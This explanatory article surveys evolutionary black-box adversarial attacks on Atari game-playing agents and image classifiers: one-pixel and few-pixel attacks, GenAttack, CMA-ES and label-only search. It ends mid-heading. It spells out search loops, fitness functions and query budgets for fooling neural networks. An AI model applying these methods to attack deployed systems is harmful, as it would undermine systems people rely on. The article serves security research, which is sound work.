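# Evolutionary black-box attacks on Atari reinforcement-learning agents, and how their success is measured

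## Atari agents, perturbed inputs and what a black-box attacker can see

In an evolutionary black-box attack on an Atari agent, an attacker who cannot see inside the agent searches for small changes to its input that make it play badly. The agent is a neural network that has learned to play one video game from the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s and 1980s. The attacker feeds the network altered screen images and records how it responds. Using evolutionary search, the attacker keeps the best alterations and varies them until one changes the network's choice of action. The attacker does not change the game program.

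Evolutionary black-box attacks on Atari agents grew out of research on adversarial examples, which are inputs that differ only slightly from ordinary ones but cause a neural network to produce a wrong output. Researchers first studied these in image classifiers. Only a few studies apply evolutionary search to Atari agents, so much of the relevant evidence comes from image classifiers or other control tasks and may not apply to a network that plays games.

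### From screen to action

Most of the experiments run on the Arcade Learning Environment, which wraps an Atari emulator so that programs can play dozens of games. As *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes, the agent sends an action, and the emulator advances the game and sends back a new screen and a reward, normally the change in score. An episode begins with a reset and usually ends when the player loses the last life. The return is the plain sum of the rewards in one episode, normally the final score.

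Between the emulator and the network sits a short chain of image processing. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set out most of it, and later agents inherited it with small changes:

1. The emulator draws a colour screen of 210×160 pixels, 60 times a second.
2. The agent chooses an action on every fourth screen only, and the emulator repeats that action in between. One decision thus covers a fifteenth of a second of play.
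3. For each pixel, the software keeps the larger of the values on the last two screens, because the console drew some objects only on alternate screens and they would otherwise flicker out of view.
4. The software converts the image to greyscale and shrinks it to 84×84 pixels.
5. It stacks the four most recent images, so that the network can work out which way things are moving, and often divides the pixel values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1.

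Step 3 and the direct resizing in step 4 come from the 2015 version of the agent, as quoted in ICLR Blog Track's *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022); the 2013 agent cropped a slightly larger image instead. These steps produce the observation, a block of 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers. An attack on the observation changes these numbers, not the colour screen, and each greyscale pixel corresponds to nearly five screen pixels. Each processed image appears in four successive observations, so a change made before stacking stays in the agent's input for four decisions, while a change made to the finished stack may last for only one.

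The observation then passes through a convolutional network, whose early layers slide small learned filters across the image to pick out local patterns. The 2013 network had two such layers, followed by a fully connected layer of 256 units. The 2015 network had three convolutional layers and a fully connected layer of 512 units. It has about 1.7 million weights, few enough that a query takes very little computation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that it played 49 games. The last layer has one output for each action the game allows, between 4 and 18 in the games that Mnih and colleagues tried. The design is the same for every game, but the weights differ, and a network trained for one game cannot play another well, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026). A victim policy, the trained network under attack, is therefore always specific to one game.

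Two common training settings can distort the measurement of an attack. Agents usually train on clipped rewards, where any gain counts as +1 and any loss as −1, and often on episodes that end when the player loses a single life. Both settings are defaults in Stable-Baselines3, a widely used library, according to its *Atari Wrappers*. An experimenter who leaves them on while testing an attack may report the clipped reward from one life instead of the score for a whole game. The emulator is also deterministic unless the experimenter adds randomness. Machado and colleagues recommend "sticky actions", which sometimes repeat the agent's previous action in place of the new one, but the library leaves them off by default.

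### Q-values and action probabilities

Three training methods recur in the attack literature, and they differ in what the finished network puts out.

In Deep Q-Network (DQN), a method from Mnih and colleagues, a network estimates a Q-value for each action. The Q-value is the total future reward to expect after taking that action and playing as well as possible from then on, with later rewards counting for less. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value.

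Advantage actor-critic (A2C) trains an actor, which outputs a probability for each action, and a critic, which estimates future reward. Actions that turn out better than the critic's estimate become more probable. A2C is a simplified form of A3C, which *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) introduced. In A3C, many copies of the agent update a shared network at different times. For A2C, OpenAI made the copies wait for one another and saw no evidence that asynchrony had helped performance.

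Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) also outputs action probabilities. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) designed it to learn several times from each batch of play. They clipped the training objective to remove the incentive to move a probability far from its old value in one update. PPO had the best average reward over the whole of training in 30 of 49 Atari games, compared with 1 for A2C.

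An attack that works with probabilities must first convert DQN's Q-values into probabilities, usually with the softmax, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), where z is the list of Q-values. Q-values of 2.0, 1.9 and 1.5 become probabilities of about 0.40, 0.36 and 0.24. If the same Q-values are ten times larger, the probabilities become about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.005. The softmax preserves the ranking of the actions, but the apparent confidence depends on the scale of the Q-values, so a "probability" of 0.73 from DQN is not comparable with one of 0.73 from PPO.

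A network that outputs true action probabilities can either sample its action from them or always take the most probable one. Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019) assume the latter in *Minimalistic Attacks*, an attack on agents playing six Atari games. A perturbation to a given observation then either changes the chosen action, which is called an action flip, or leaves it unchanged. When the action is sampled, the effect is a matter of degree, because a perturbation can make a good action less likely even if it remains the most probable.

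### What the attacker is trying to minimise

In an observation attack, the attacker intercepts the observations that pass from the emulator to the network. In the definition given by Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, the attacker sees the true observation sₜ at each decision and gives the victim policy an altered one. The policy picks an action based on the altered observation, and the game then continues from its real state. For example, if a perturbation makes the paddle in Pong appear lower than its actual position, the agent may move it the wrong way.

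Write δₜ for the perturbation at step t, π for the victim policy, r for the reward and T for the length of the episode. The attacker's true goal is then:

Choose δ₁, …, δ_T to minimise E[Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ)], where aₜ ∼ π(· | sₜ + δₜ) and ‖δₜ‖ ≤ ε for every t.

The attacker seeks to minimize the agent's expected return while keeping the size of each perturbation within a cap ε. The cap applies to each observation separately and does not limit how many observations the attacker alters, so an attack can satisfy it whether it alters six frames or all of them.

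An attacker cannot easily target an agent's total reward directly. A wrong move may affect the score only much later (Mnih and colleagues mention delays of thousands of time steps), and every perturbation also changes which observations come next. Many attacks therefore aim only to change the agent's action on the current observation. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) criticises gradient-based attacks for this short horizon and favours methods that learn from future rewards. Qu and colleagues defend the narrower aim by arguing that any departure from the best action must lower the total reward. This holds only if the original action was the best one and strictly better than its replacement. Trained agents do not always choose the best action, and several moves may be equally good while the ball in Pong is far away. A changed action is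 therefore evidence of a lower total reward, but does not guarantee one.

### How small is a small perturbation?

In the attacker's cap, ‖δ‖ is a norm, a single number that measures the size of the perturbation δ. Different norms can rank the same perturbations in opposite orders. Take a strip of four greyscale pixels with values 0, 120, 120 and 200 on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Perturbation A turns the first pixel from black to white and leaves the rest unchanged, so δ = (255, 0, 0, 0). Perturbation B changes every pixel by two grey levels, so δ = (2, −2, 2, −2).

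| Norm | What it measures | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of values changed | 1 | 4 |
| L1 | sum of the absolute changes | 255 | 8 |
| L2 | square root of the sum of squared changes | 255 | 4 |
| L∞ | largest single change | 255 | 2 |

By L0, perturbation A is the smallest change possible. By L∞ it is the largest possible, since no pixel can move further than from 0 to 255. A few-pixel attack sets its limit in L0, and so permits a jump from black to white as long as few pixels make it. (L0 is not a norm in the strict mathematical sense, but the literature treats it as one.)

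Adding one grey level to all 28,224 values of a full-size observation gives an L∞ of 1, an L2 of 168 and an L1 of 28,224. Changing a single value from black to white gives an L2 of 255 and an L1 of 255. The single-value change is therefore a little larger by L2, but more than a hundred times smaller by L1. Describing an attack's perturbations as "small" means little unless the norm and the pixel scale are also given.

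Sun and colleagues object to norm bounds for a different reason. In their example from a driving simulator, noise with an L∞ limit of 15/255 is plainly visible but leaves every pedestrian in the same place. They argue that such noise barely changes the image's meaning, and that recent defences can remove it for this reason. The objection is weaker for few-pixel attacks on Atari, because the ball in Pong is only a small bright patch.

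### Four levels of access

An attacker must always be able to modify the victim policy's observations. Levels of access differ in what information the attacker gets about the policy, and how the attacker searches for the perturbation δ depends on that information.

An attacker with **weights and gradients**, or white-box access, knows the network completely. A single backward pass yields the gradient, which shows for each of the 28,224 input values whether raising it would help the attack and by how much.

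Under **score-based access**, the attacker can give the victim policy an input and read its action probabilities or Q-values, but can't see the policy's internals. Each input submitted counts as one query. Qu and colleagues assume this level of access. Evolutionary search relies on scores to compare perturbations that fail to change the action. For example, a perturbation that lowers the chosen action's probability from 0.9 to 0.6 is a better starting point than one that has no effect.

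With **action-only access**, the attacker learns only which action the victim policy chose. Even in a game with 18 actions, each query gives the attacker at most about 4.2 bits of information, and a perturbation that almost changes the action looks the same as one that has no effect.

An attacker with **no queries** must prepare the attack without interacting with the victim policy. The standard method is a transfer attack. The attacker trains a substitute network on the same task, computes perturbations using full access to its gradients, and applies them to the victim policy in the hope that both networks share the same weaknesses. In an example from He and colleagues, the attacker faces an unknown PPO agent and trains a DQN agent as the substitute. This method requires a copy of the game and the computing power to train an agent on it.

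Authors apply the label "black-box" to all of the last three levels, so two black-box attacks may rest on very different assumptions. Some methods also fit more than one level. *SEBA* (2025), a later attack on agents that play from pixels, queries the victim 400,000 times during a training phase and not at all during the attack.

### The fast gradient sign method

The first attacks on Atari agents borrowed a white-box technique from image classification. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) motivates the technique with a linear function whose output is the weighted sum w·x of n inputs. If an attacker may change each input by at most ε, the output rises most when every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The increase is ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight, so even a small ε can have a large effect when there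 are many inputs. For an Atari observation with ε = 0.001 on the 0-to-1 scale, the output of such a function would shift by about 28 times the average size of a weight.

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)),

where η is the perturbation, θ the network's weights, x the input, y the correct label and J the loss, which is high when the network gives the wrong answer. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss once, keeps only the sign of each component, and moves every pixel by ε accordingly. On image classifiers this crude step did great damage. With ε = 0.25 it drove a simple classifier of handwritten digits to an error rate of 99.9%, and a stronger network to 89.4%.

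### Huang et al. (2017)

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, applied FGSM to game-playing agents. They describe this as the first study of adversarial examples against an already trained reinforcement-learning agent. They attacked agents trained with DQN, A3C and trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a forerunner of PPO, on four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders). For each game and method, they trained five policies from different random starting weights and kept up to three of the best. Every reported return is an average over ten episodes.

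FGSM needs a correct label, which a game does not provide. Huang and colleagues used the action the victim policy ranked highest, which assumes that the agent plays well. DQN chooses the action with the highest Q-value, and tiny changes to the input almost never change which action that is, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. They therefore applied a softmax to the Q-values to compute the perturbation, but left the agent unchanged during play.

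They compared three norms with matched budgets. The L∞ attacker could change each of the d input values by up to ε. The L2 attacker had a total budget of ε√d and the L1 attacker had one of εd, and both could concentrate their changes on the pixels that mattered most. At ε = 0.001 and d = 28,224, the L1 budget is about 28, enough to change 28 values from black to white.

In the white-box tests, every combination of game and training method was vulnerable. In many cases, the L∞ attack with ε = 0.001 cut the return by 50% or more. DQN policies were the most vulnerable, especially to L∞ attacks on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. For the same ε, the L1 attack cut the return most, by changing a few pixels by a large amount. In one Pong example, it added a fake ball below the real one, and the agent lost the point.

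One grey level on the 0-to-1 scale is 1/255, or about 0.004, so a perturbation of 0.001 is about a quarter of the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can store. Huang and colleagues present this as proof that the change is invisible. They are right, but saving the altered image in 8-bit form and reloading it would erase the perturbation. An attacker can therefore deliver it only by writing directly to the network's decimal inputs, after the image processing. Qu and colleagues, by contrast, restrict their perturbations to whole grey levels.

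For the black-box tests, Huang and colleagues used transfer attacks, which made no queries to the victim policy. In one version, the attacker knew the training method and network design and computed perturbations on another policy trained the same way. In the other, the attacker did not know the training method and used a policy trained by a different one. White-box attacks did the most harm, followed by transfer between policies trained by the same method, then transfer between methods. Transfer between methods still lowered returns significantly in most games, especially at larger ε. The L1 attack lost almost none of its strength in transfer for most combinations of game and method. Huang and colleagues plotted these results as curves and ranked them in words, but gave no summary percentage to compare with the 50% from the white-box tests. For Seaquest with A3C, only one policy met their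 standard, so they could not test transfer between policies trained by the same method.

The L1 results are the most relevant to few-pixel attacks because they suggest that a few strong changes can do more harm than a faint change to every pixel, and that such changes transfer between networks. But Huang and colleagues chose the pixels using gradients from either the victim policy or a substitute. Two years later, Qu and colleagues still described attacks that rely on querying the victim policy as rare in reinforcement learning. The wider field has since grown, and in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) sort the work of 2021 to 2025 into attacks on states, actions, rewards and the model itself, with perturbed observations among the most studied.

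## How evolutionary search looks for a perturbation

Huang and colleagues had access to gradients, but an attacker without them must find the pixels worth changing by trial and error. Evolutionary search organises these trials. The main methods came from attacks on image classifiers published between 2017 and 2024. The algorithms need little rewriting because a victim policy assigns each observation to one of a fixed set of actions, much as a classifier assigns each image to one of a fixed set of classes.

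### One generation, step by step

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*, reduce evolutionary algorithms to one loop of selecting parents, varying them and updating the population. In a one-pixel attack on a Pong agent, with invented numbers, the loop runs like this:

1. **Encode.** The attacker writes each candidate as a short list of numbers. The list (40, 20, 200) means "set the pixel in column 40, row 20 to grey level 200". The first population is random.
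2. **Query.** The attacker applies each candidate to the observation, presents the result to the victim policy and reads the output.
3. **Score.** The attacker turns the output into a fitness. Suppose the policy normally gives "up" a probability of 0.70 and "down" 0.20. Candidate A shifts these to 0.66 and 0.24, and candidate B to 0.50 and 0.41. Neither flips the action, but B comes closer. Margin fitness, the best other action's probability minus the original action's, is −0.42 for A and −0.09 for B.
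4. **Select.** B is more likely than A to survive and to become a parent.
5. **Vary.** The attacker makes new candidates from the survivors, for example by moving B's pixel one column to the left or by giving it A's grey level.
6. **Stop.** The loop ends when a candidate flips the action or the query budget runs out.

The fitness score is the search's only source of information about the victim. If every candidate scores the same, selection cannot favor any of them, and the search becomes random guessing.

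### How many candidates there are

An 84×84 image has 7,056 pixels, and each can take 256 grey levels, so there are 7,056 × 256 = 1,806,336 ways to set one pixel. An attacker making 10,000 queries a second could try them all in three minutes. The agent chooses an action every fifteenth of a second of play, so the attacker would have to pause the game to do this. If the attacker can also choose which of the four stacked images to alter, there are 7.2 million options. Changing two pixels in one image gives about 1.6 trillion options, which would take more than five years to try at the same rate.

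A dense perturbation, which may change every value in the stack, has 28,224 dimensions. Estimating a single gradient by brute force takes 56,448 queries, because the attacker nudges each value up and then down and compares the two outputs. The same calculation in *GenAttack* (Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) gives 536,406 queries for a photograph classifier with 299×299 colour inputs.

One remedy is a sparse encoding, which describes only the pixels that change. On a greyscale image, a one-pixel candidate needs three numbers (column, row and grey level) and a five-pixel candidate needs fifteen, instead of the 7,056 needed to describe every pixel. The set of possible perturbations is still large, but a small change to these numbers usually moves a pixel a short way or alters its shade a little. This can help the search if neighbouring pixels tend to affect the victim in similar ways.

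### Genetic algorithms

A genetic algorithm makes new candidates by crossover, which mixes the values of two parents, and mutation, which adds random changes. GenAttack is the standard example from image classification. Alzantot and colleagues designed it for targeted attacks, in which the attacker names the wrong class in advance. (An untargeted attack accepts any wrong class. For a policy, the equivalents are forcing one particular action and forcing any other action.) The fitness of a perturbed image x is

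F(x) = log f_t(x) − log Σ_{c≠t} f_c(x),

where f_c(x) is the victim's probability for class c and t is the target class. The fitness rises when the target gains probability at the expense of the other classes.

In each generation, GenAttack copies the best candidate, the elite, unchanged into the next population, so the best fitness never falls. It draws the parents of the remaining candidates at random, with probabilities given by a softmax over fitness. A child takes each pixel value from one parent or the other. Mutation then adds uniform noise to a random subset of the values, and clipping brings every value back within the L∞ cap.

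The published crossover rule works as intended only with positive numbers, such as the selection probabilities. It takes a share F₁/(F₁ + F₂) of the values from the first parent, where F₁ and F₂ are the parents' fitnesses, but fitness is negative whenever the target's probability is below one half. With fitnesses of −1 and −3, the better parent would supply only a quarter of the values.

Alzantot and colleagues tested the attack on three standard image collections: MNIST (28×28 greyscale digits), CIFAR-10 (32×32 colour pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (large photographs). It succeeded on every MNIST image tested, 96.5% of the CIFAR-10 images and all 100 ImageNet images. Among successful attacks, the median number of queries was 996 on MNIST, 804 on CIFAR-10 and 11,081 on ImageNet. ZOO, an earlier attack that estimates gradients value by value, needed more than two million queries on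 each collection and succeeded on only 18% of the ImageNet images. An Atari observation has 28,224 values, compared with 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image and 268,203 for an ImageNet input.

GenAttack kept its ImageNet query count low by evolving a smaller noise image, which it enlarged to fit the photograph, and by reducing the mutation rate and range whenever progress stalled. Without these measures, the median was 97,493 queries. GenAttack also used a very small population of six. A larger population needed fewer generations, but every member requires a query in each generation, and six gave a reasonable balance in a test on 20 images.

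A genetic algorithm needs the victim's scores but not its gradients, so it can work even when a processing step blocks gradient attacks. When a defence compressed each image as a JPEG before classifying it, GenAttack still succeeded on 89% of ImageNet images, with a looser perturbation cap of 0.15, while ZOO failed on all of them. On Atari, an attacker could in principle search for a perturbation to the colour screen, before it is converted to greyscale and shrunk. Qu and colleagues chose a genetic algorithm for their attack on Atari agents.

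### Differential evolution and the one-pixel attack

Differential evolution makes a new candidate by adding the scaled difference between two members of the population to a third:

child = x_{r1} + F · (x_{r2} − x_{r3}),

where r1, r2 and r3 are random picks and F is here a scale factor, often 0.5. Take the one-pixel candidates (40, 20, 200), (50, 30, 250) and (44, 26, 150). Half the difference between the last two is (3, 2, 50), so the child is (43, 22, 250). The child then competes with one parent only, and the fitter of the two stays. While the population is scattered across the image, the differences are large and the children land far away. As the population gathers around a promising spot, the differences shrink and the search becomes finer without anyone setting a step size. The victim's scores matter only for deciding which of two candidates is better.

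*One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) used this method to attack image classifiers by changing a single pixel. Each candidate consisted of two coordinates and three colour values. A population of 400 evolved for at most 100 generations, without crossover. The search stopped early once the target class's probability passed 50% on CIFAR-10, or once the true class's probability fell below 5% on ImageNet. The paper prints the formula with a plus sign inside the brackets, where differential evolution takes a difference.

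The success rates depend heavily on the test images. Changing one pixel changed the class of 64% to 73% of images, depending on the network, in a version of the CIFAR-10 test set from the competition site Kaggle, which contains blurred, rotated and otherwise altered pictures. The range was 23% to 35% on the original test set. Su and colleagues attribute the drop to cleaner images, on which the networks are more accurate and more confident. But they also changed other conditions: they attacked only correctly classified images, altered two of the networks slightly and used a smaller search for the targeted attacks. On ImageNet, the attack changed the class of 16% of 150 images. The average number of queries was between 12,400 and 25,600.

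Randomly chosen one-pixel changes also fooled the three networks on 50%, 42% and 16% of the Kaggle images, compared with 69%, 73% and 64% for differential evolution. Evolution helped most on the third network. Its advantage may come partly from using more evaluations, because the paper gives the random search 100 tries per image in one sentence and 80,000 evaluations in another. An Atari experiment needs a random-search baseline with the same number of queries to show that evolution helps.

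In *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026) examined 32 studies published from 2017 to early 2026. They found that differential evolution was still the dominant approach, though faster methods that first look for influential pixels were becoming more common. They also criticise the field for relying on small benchmark datasets and inconsistent measures. The review covers only computer-vision tasks such as classification and segmentation, so it provides no evidence about game-playing policies.

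### Evolution strategies and natural evolution strategies

Evolution strategies draw new candidates from a bell-shaped probability distribution and then move or reshape the distribution. The simplest, the (1+1)-ES, has one parent and one child per generation. *Yet Another but More Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attack* (Meunier, Atif and Teytaud, 2019) gives a version in which the child replaces the parent if it scores at least as well, and the step size then doubles. After a failure, the step size shrinks by a factor of 2^(1/4). One success and four failures therefore leave the step size unchanged, so it settles where about one child in five replaces its parent.

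A natural evolution strategy (NES) uses random samples to estimate a gradient. Let μ be the centre of the distribution, σ its width, z a vector of independent standard normal draws and F the fitness. The attacker wants to raise the average fitness of the samples, E[F(μ + σz)]. The gradient of this average with respect to μ is E[F(μ + σz) z]/σ, which the attacker can estimate from n samples:

g = (1 / nσ) Σᵢ F(μ + σzᵢ) zᵢ, followed by μ ← μ + ηg,

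where η is the step length. Suppose the attacker tests z and its mirror image −z, and the victim's confidence drops more for z. The two terms then add up to a push in the direction of z. Each pair of queries thus tests a change to all 28,224 values at once, where the value-by-value method tests one. The price is noise, because a few dozen random directions give only a rough picture of a gradient in so many dimensions.

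NES needs fitness values that vary with small changes to the input. Its basic form also uses the size of those values, so multiplying them all by ten makes every step ten times longer. Differential evolution and the (1+1)-ES only compare fitness values, so the scale does not affect them. A DQN's Q-values have no fixed scale. If the fitness is the gap between two raw Q-values, an attacker can run a comparison-based search unchanged on any DQN, but has to adjust the step length for NES or first convert the fitness values to ranks.

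### CMA-ES and the covariance matrix

Covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES) also learns which values should change together. It samples λ candidates from a normal distribution with mean m, step size σ and covariance matrix C. The diagonal entries of C set how widely each value varies, and the off-diagonal entries set how strongly each pair varies together. If candidates that brighten two neighbouring pixels keep scoring well, the entry for that pair grows, and later candidates brighten the two together more often.

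Luo, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Evolution Attack On Neural Networks*, explain the updates in an attack on classifiers. After ranking the candidates, the algorithm moves m to a weighted average of the best ones. It then updates the matrix in two ways, which combine into

C ← (1 − c₁ − c_μ) C + c₁ p pᵀ + c_μ Σᵢ wᵢ yᵢ yᵢᵀ.

Here yᵢ is the step from the old mean to the i-th best candidate, divided by σ, and wᵢ is that candidate's weight. The vector p is a running average of the mean's recent moves, and c₁ and c_μ are learning rates. The term with p stretches the distribution in the direction the mean has been moving, and the sum stretches it towards the current generation's best candidates. The victim's scores affect this update only by determining how the candidates are ranked.

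For a dense perturbation of an Atari observation, the covariance matrix C has 28,224² entries, or about 797 million. Stored as 4-byte numbers, it fills 3.2 gigabytes, and sampling from it requires computationally intensive matrix operations. The usual population size for CMA-ES, 4 + ⌊3 ln n⌋, gives only 34 candidates per generation, and 34 queries provide far too little data to estimate covariances for hundreds of millions of pairs of values. A diagonal version of CMA-ES keeps only the 28,224 entries on the diagonal. It can still learn which values to change most, but not which ones to change together.

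Tiling instead reduces the number of variables. The attacker divides the image into squares and adds the same amount to every pixel in a square. Meunier and colleagues took the idea from earlier gradient-estimation attacks, whose designers had noticed that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients. With 7×7-pixel tiles on each of the four Atari images, the search has 576 variables and the full covariance matrix has about 332,000 entries, which a laptop can handle.

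A larger population does not always improve CMA-ES. Luo and colleagues ran several evolutionary algorithms until each attack succeeded, then compared the sizes of the perturbations. On MNIST, CMA-ES found smaller perturbations with a population of 25 (an average L2 of 1.46) than with 100 (1.83). On CIFAR-10, whose images have about four times as many values, the larger population did better (2.83 against 3.43). They did not report how many queries these improvements required.

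### Success by perturbation strength

*Black-box adversarial attacks using Evolution Strategies* (Qiu, Custode and Iacca, 2021) compared the (1+1)-ES, NES and CMA-ES on ImageNet classifiers. Each candidate was a 32×32 colour noise image, enlarged to cover the 224×224 photograph. The search therefore had 3,072 variables, few enough for CMA-ES to use a full covariance matrix. Each method was allowed 10,000 queries per image. The table shows how often each method changed ResNet-50's predicted class as the L∞ cap rose (on a 0-to-1 pixel scale). Mean query counts are in brackets, with failed attacks counted as 10,000.

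| L∞ cap | (1+1)-ES | NES | CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 22.1% (8,010) | 35.7% (6,936) | 83.5% (3,219) |
| 0.03 | 48.6% (5,245) | 71.0% (3,523) | 99.6% (701) |
| 0.05 | 70.7% (2,994) | 89.8% (1,496) | 99.9% (294) |
| 0.07 | 86.4% (1,417) | 96.6% (614) | 100% (125) |
| 0.09 | 95.3% (495) | 98.9% (250) | 100% (60) |

The methods differ most when the task is hard. At a cap of 0.07, each method's median attack took four queries or fewer, so the first random candidates usually succeeded with almost no evolution. At 0.01, CMA-ES succeeded more than twice as often as NES. In targeted attacks on the same network, CMA-ES succeeded on 77% of images, against 6% for the (1+1)-ES and 4% for NES. But Qiu and colleagues ran NES with a population of one, so each gradient estimate came from a single sample, while CMA-ES used 25 candidates per generation. The results are weak evidence of how a well-tuned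 NES would compare.

Meunier and colleagues also attacked ImageNet classifiers and found smaller differences between methods. On the Inception-v3 network, with a cap of 0.05 and 10,000 queries, full CMA-ES with tiling changed the class of 99.2% of images, using 630 queries on average. The diagonal version reached 98.7% with an average of 623 queries, and a (1+1)-ES reached 97.3% with 510. The gaps were wider for targeted attacks with up to 100,000 queries, where full CMA-ES reached 100%, the diagonal version 94% and the (1+1)-ES 83%. Forcing one particular class apparently benefits from the precision of a full covariance matrix.

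In Qiu and colleagues' tests, the (1+1)-ES reached only 69.5% on Inception-v3 with the same cap and budget. Meunier and colleagues used a different tile size and drew their steps from a Cauchy distribution, which occasionally produces very large ones. They also kept the perturbation within the cap by passing it through a tanh function, whereas Qiu and colleagues cut off values that exceeded the cap. The two groups attacked different images, but the gap of 28 percentage points suggests that these details can matter as much as the choice of algorithm.

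Tiles also make random noise more harmful. Meunier and colleagues gave each tile a random shift of +ε or −ε and found that a single try often fooled the classifier, which explains the very low medians in both studies. The most damaging number of tiles was the same for all the networks and noise levels they tested. These results may not hold for Atari screens, which are mostly flat colour with a few tiny objects. A 7×7 tile is larger than the ball in Pong, so a tiled perturbation can shift the brightness around the ball but cannot add a second one.

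### Searching with only the chosen label

When the victim outputs only its chosen class or action, these methods have no scores to guide them. Label-only attacks therefore work in the opposite direction, starting from a heavily altered image that the victim already gets wrong and shrinking the alteration, with queries used only to check that the answer stays wrong. The fitness is the size of the perturbation, which the attacker can calculate without the victim.

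SparseEvo, from Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2022), in *Query Efficient Decision Based Sparse Attacks Against Black-Box Deep Learning Models*, applies this idea to few-pixel attacks on classifiers. It needs the original image x and a starting image x′ that already gets the wrong label, such as x with heavy speckled noise. Each candidate is a string v of zeros and ones, with one bit per pixel. A 0 keeps the pixel from x, and a 1 takes it from x′. The search decides only which pixels to change, because the starting image fixes their colours. Each generation then proceeds as follows:

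1. Pick two random candidates and build a mixed string by taking each bit from one or the other.
2. Keep a 1 from the best candidate only where the mixed string also has a 1.
3. Turn a small random fraction of the remaining 1s into 0s.
4. Build the image and query the victim. If the label is still wrong, the fitness is the L2 distance from x, and lower is better. If the victim has recovered the correct label, the fitness is infinite.
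5. If the new candidate beats the worst member of the population, it takes that member's place.

Every child changes a subset of the pixels that its best parent changes, so the perturbation can only become sparser. Against ResNet-50 on ImageNet, 2,000 queries reduced the median untargeted perturbation to 0.08% of the pixels, or about 40 out of 50,176. Targeted attacks needed ten times as many queries and changed about 380 pixels. Pointwise, an earlier label-only attack that restores one colour value at a time, made almost no progress on the targeted task with the same number of queries.

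Vo and colleagues argue that CMA-ES is a poor fit for this problem because it samples continuous values, while choosing pixels is a yes-or-no decision. For dense perturbations, Tajima and Ono (2024) showed in *EvolBA* that CMA-ES can work with labels alone. EvolBA searches along the decision boundary, the surface in the space of images where the victim's answer changes. It starts from a misclassified image and moves towards the original by binary search, repeatedly halving the distance until it is just on the misclassified side of the boundary. It then samples candidates around that point with a diagonal CMA-ES. If candidates return to the correct label, EvolBA reverses their direction and uses them to calculate the next step too. After moving along the boundary, it runs the binary search again.

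Tajima and Ono's attack, EvolBA, optimised all 150,528 values of a 224×224 colour image, without tiling, and was tested on 50 ImageNet images. After 30,000 queries on the network VGG19, EvolBA's images were an average L2 distance of 3.09 from the originals. The distance was 3.28 for HopSkipJump, which estimates the direction of the boundary from random samples, and 3.86 for the simpler Boundary Attack. HopSkipJump did better on ResNet-50 (3.07 against 3.52), and it was ahead on both networks after 2,000 queries. EvolBA's advantage was therefore modest and appeared late. It won by a large margin only on Inception-v3, where it reached 1.85 while HopSkipJump barely made progress and ended at 31.48.

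Dong and colleagues see a broad shift in this literature from attacks that use scores to attacks that use less feedback. Evolution is no longer the only option for few-pixel search. *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a progression from the one-pixel attack to later methods based on reinforcement learning and Bayesian search. *RLGPA* (2026) still counts the evolutionary attack SparseEvo among the strong label-only methods. When scores are available, a well-designed random search is hard to beat. *Sparse-RS* reports higher untargeted success than every other few-pixel attack in its tests, including those with gradient access.

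### From classifiers to policies

Dong and colleagues describe evolutionary input attacks on images, text, speech, graphs and malware, but none on a game-playing policy. The same loop can attack such a policy, as Qu and colleagues showed with their genetic attack. Encoding, querying and selection work in the same way, with the policy's original action in place of the correct class. A targeted attack has far fewer possible targets, at most 18 actions compared with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. SparseEvo's starting image could be a recorded observation from the same game on which the policy chose a different action. Whether this would give perturbations as sparse as those on photographs is untested.

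A policy that samples its actions is a bigger obstacle, because SparseEvo and EvolBA assume that the same input always gets the same answer. One query may return "up" and the next "down" for an identical observation, so a binary search could discard the correct half of the range after one unlucky draw. Alzantot and colleagues faced a similar problem with a defence that randomly altered each image. They averaged the fitness over 32 queries per candidate and still succeeded on 70% of CIFAR-10 images, under a looser cap, but the median rose to 5,888 evaluations of 32 queries each. An attacker who sees the action probabilities avoids the problem, because these stay the same for a given observation.

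The other main difference is that a policy acts over time. A classifier attack can use 30,000 queries on one photograph, but a policy makes 900 decisions in one minute of play. Attacking every decision with that many queries would take 27 million. Consecutive observations share three of their four images, so an attacker could start each search from the previous solution. This warm start isn't available when the inputs are unrelated photographs.

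## The genetic attack that changes a few pixels

The most direct evidence on evolutionary attacks against Atari agents comes from *Minimalistic Attacks*, which Qu and colleagues first posted in November 2019. *IEEE Transactions on Cognitive and Developmental Systems* published the journal version online in February 2020 and in print in December 2021.

Most earlier attacks on game-playing agents used gradients and changed every pixel of every observation. Qu and colleagues wanted to know how little an attacker needs, so they let it read only the action probabilities, change only a few pixels (in the extreme case one), and attack only at selected moments. A genetic algorithm searches for the pixels, and a rule based on entropy selects the moments.

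### Margin fitness

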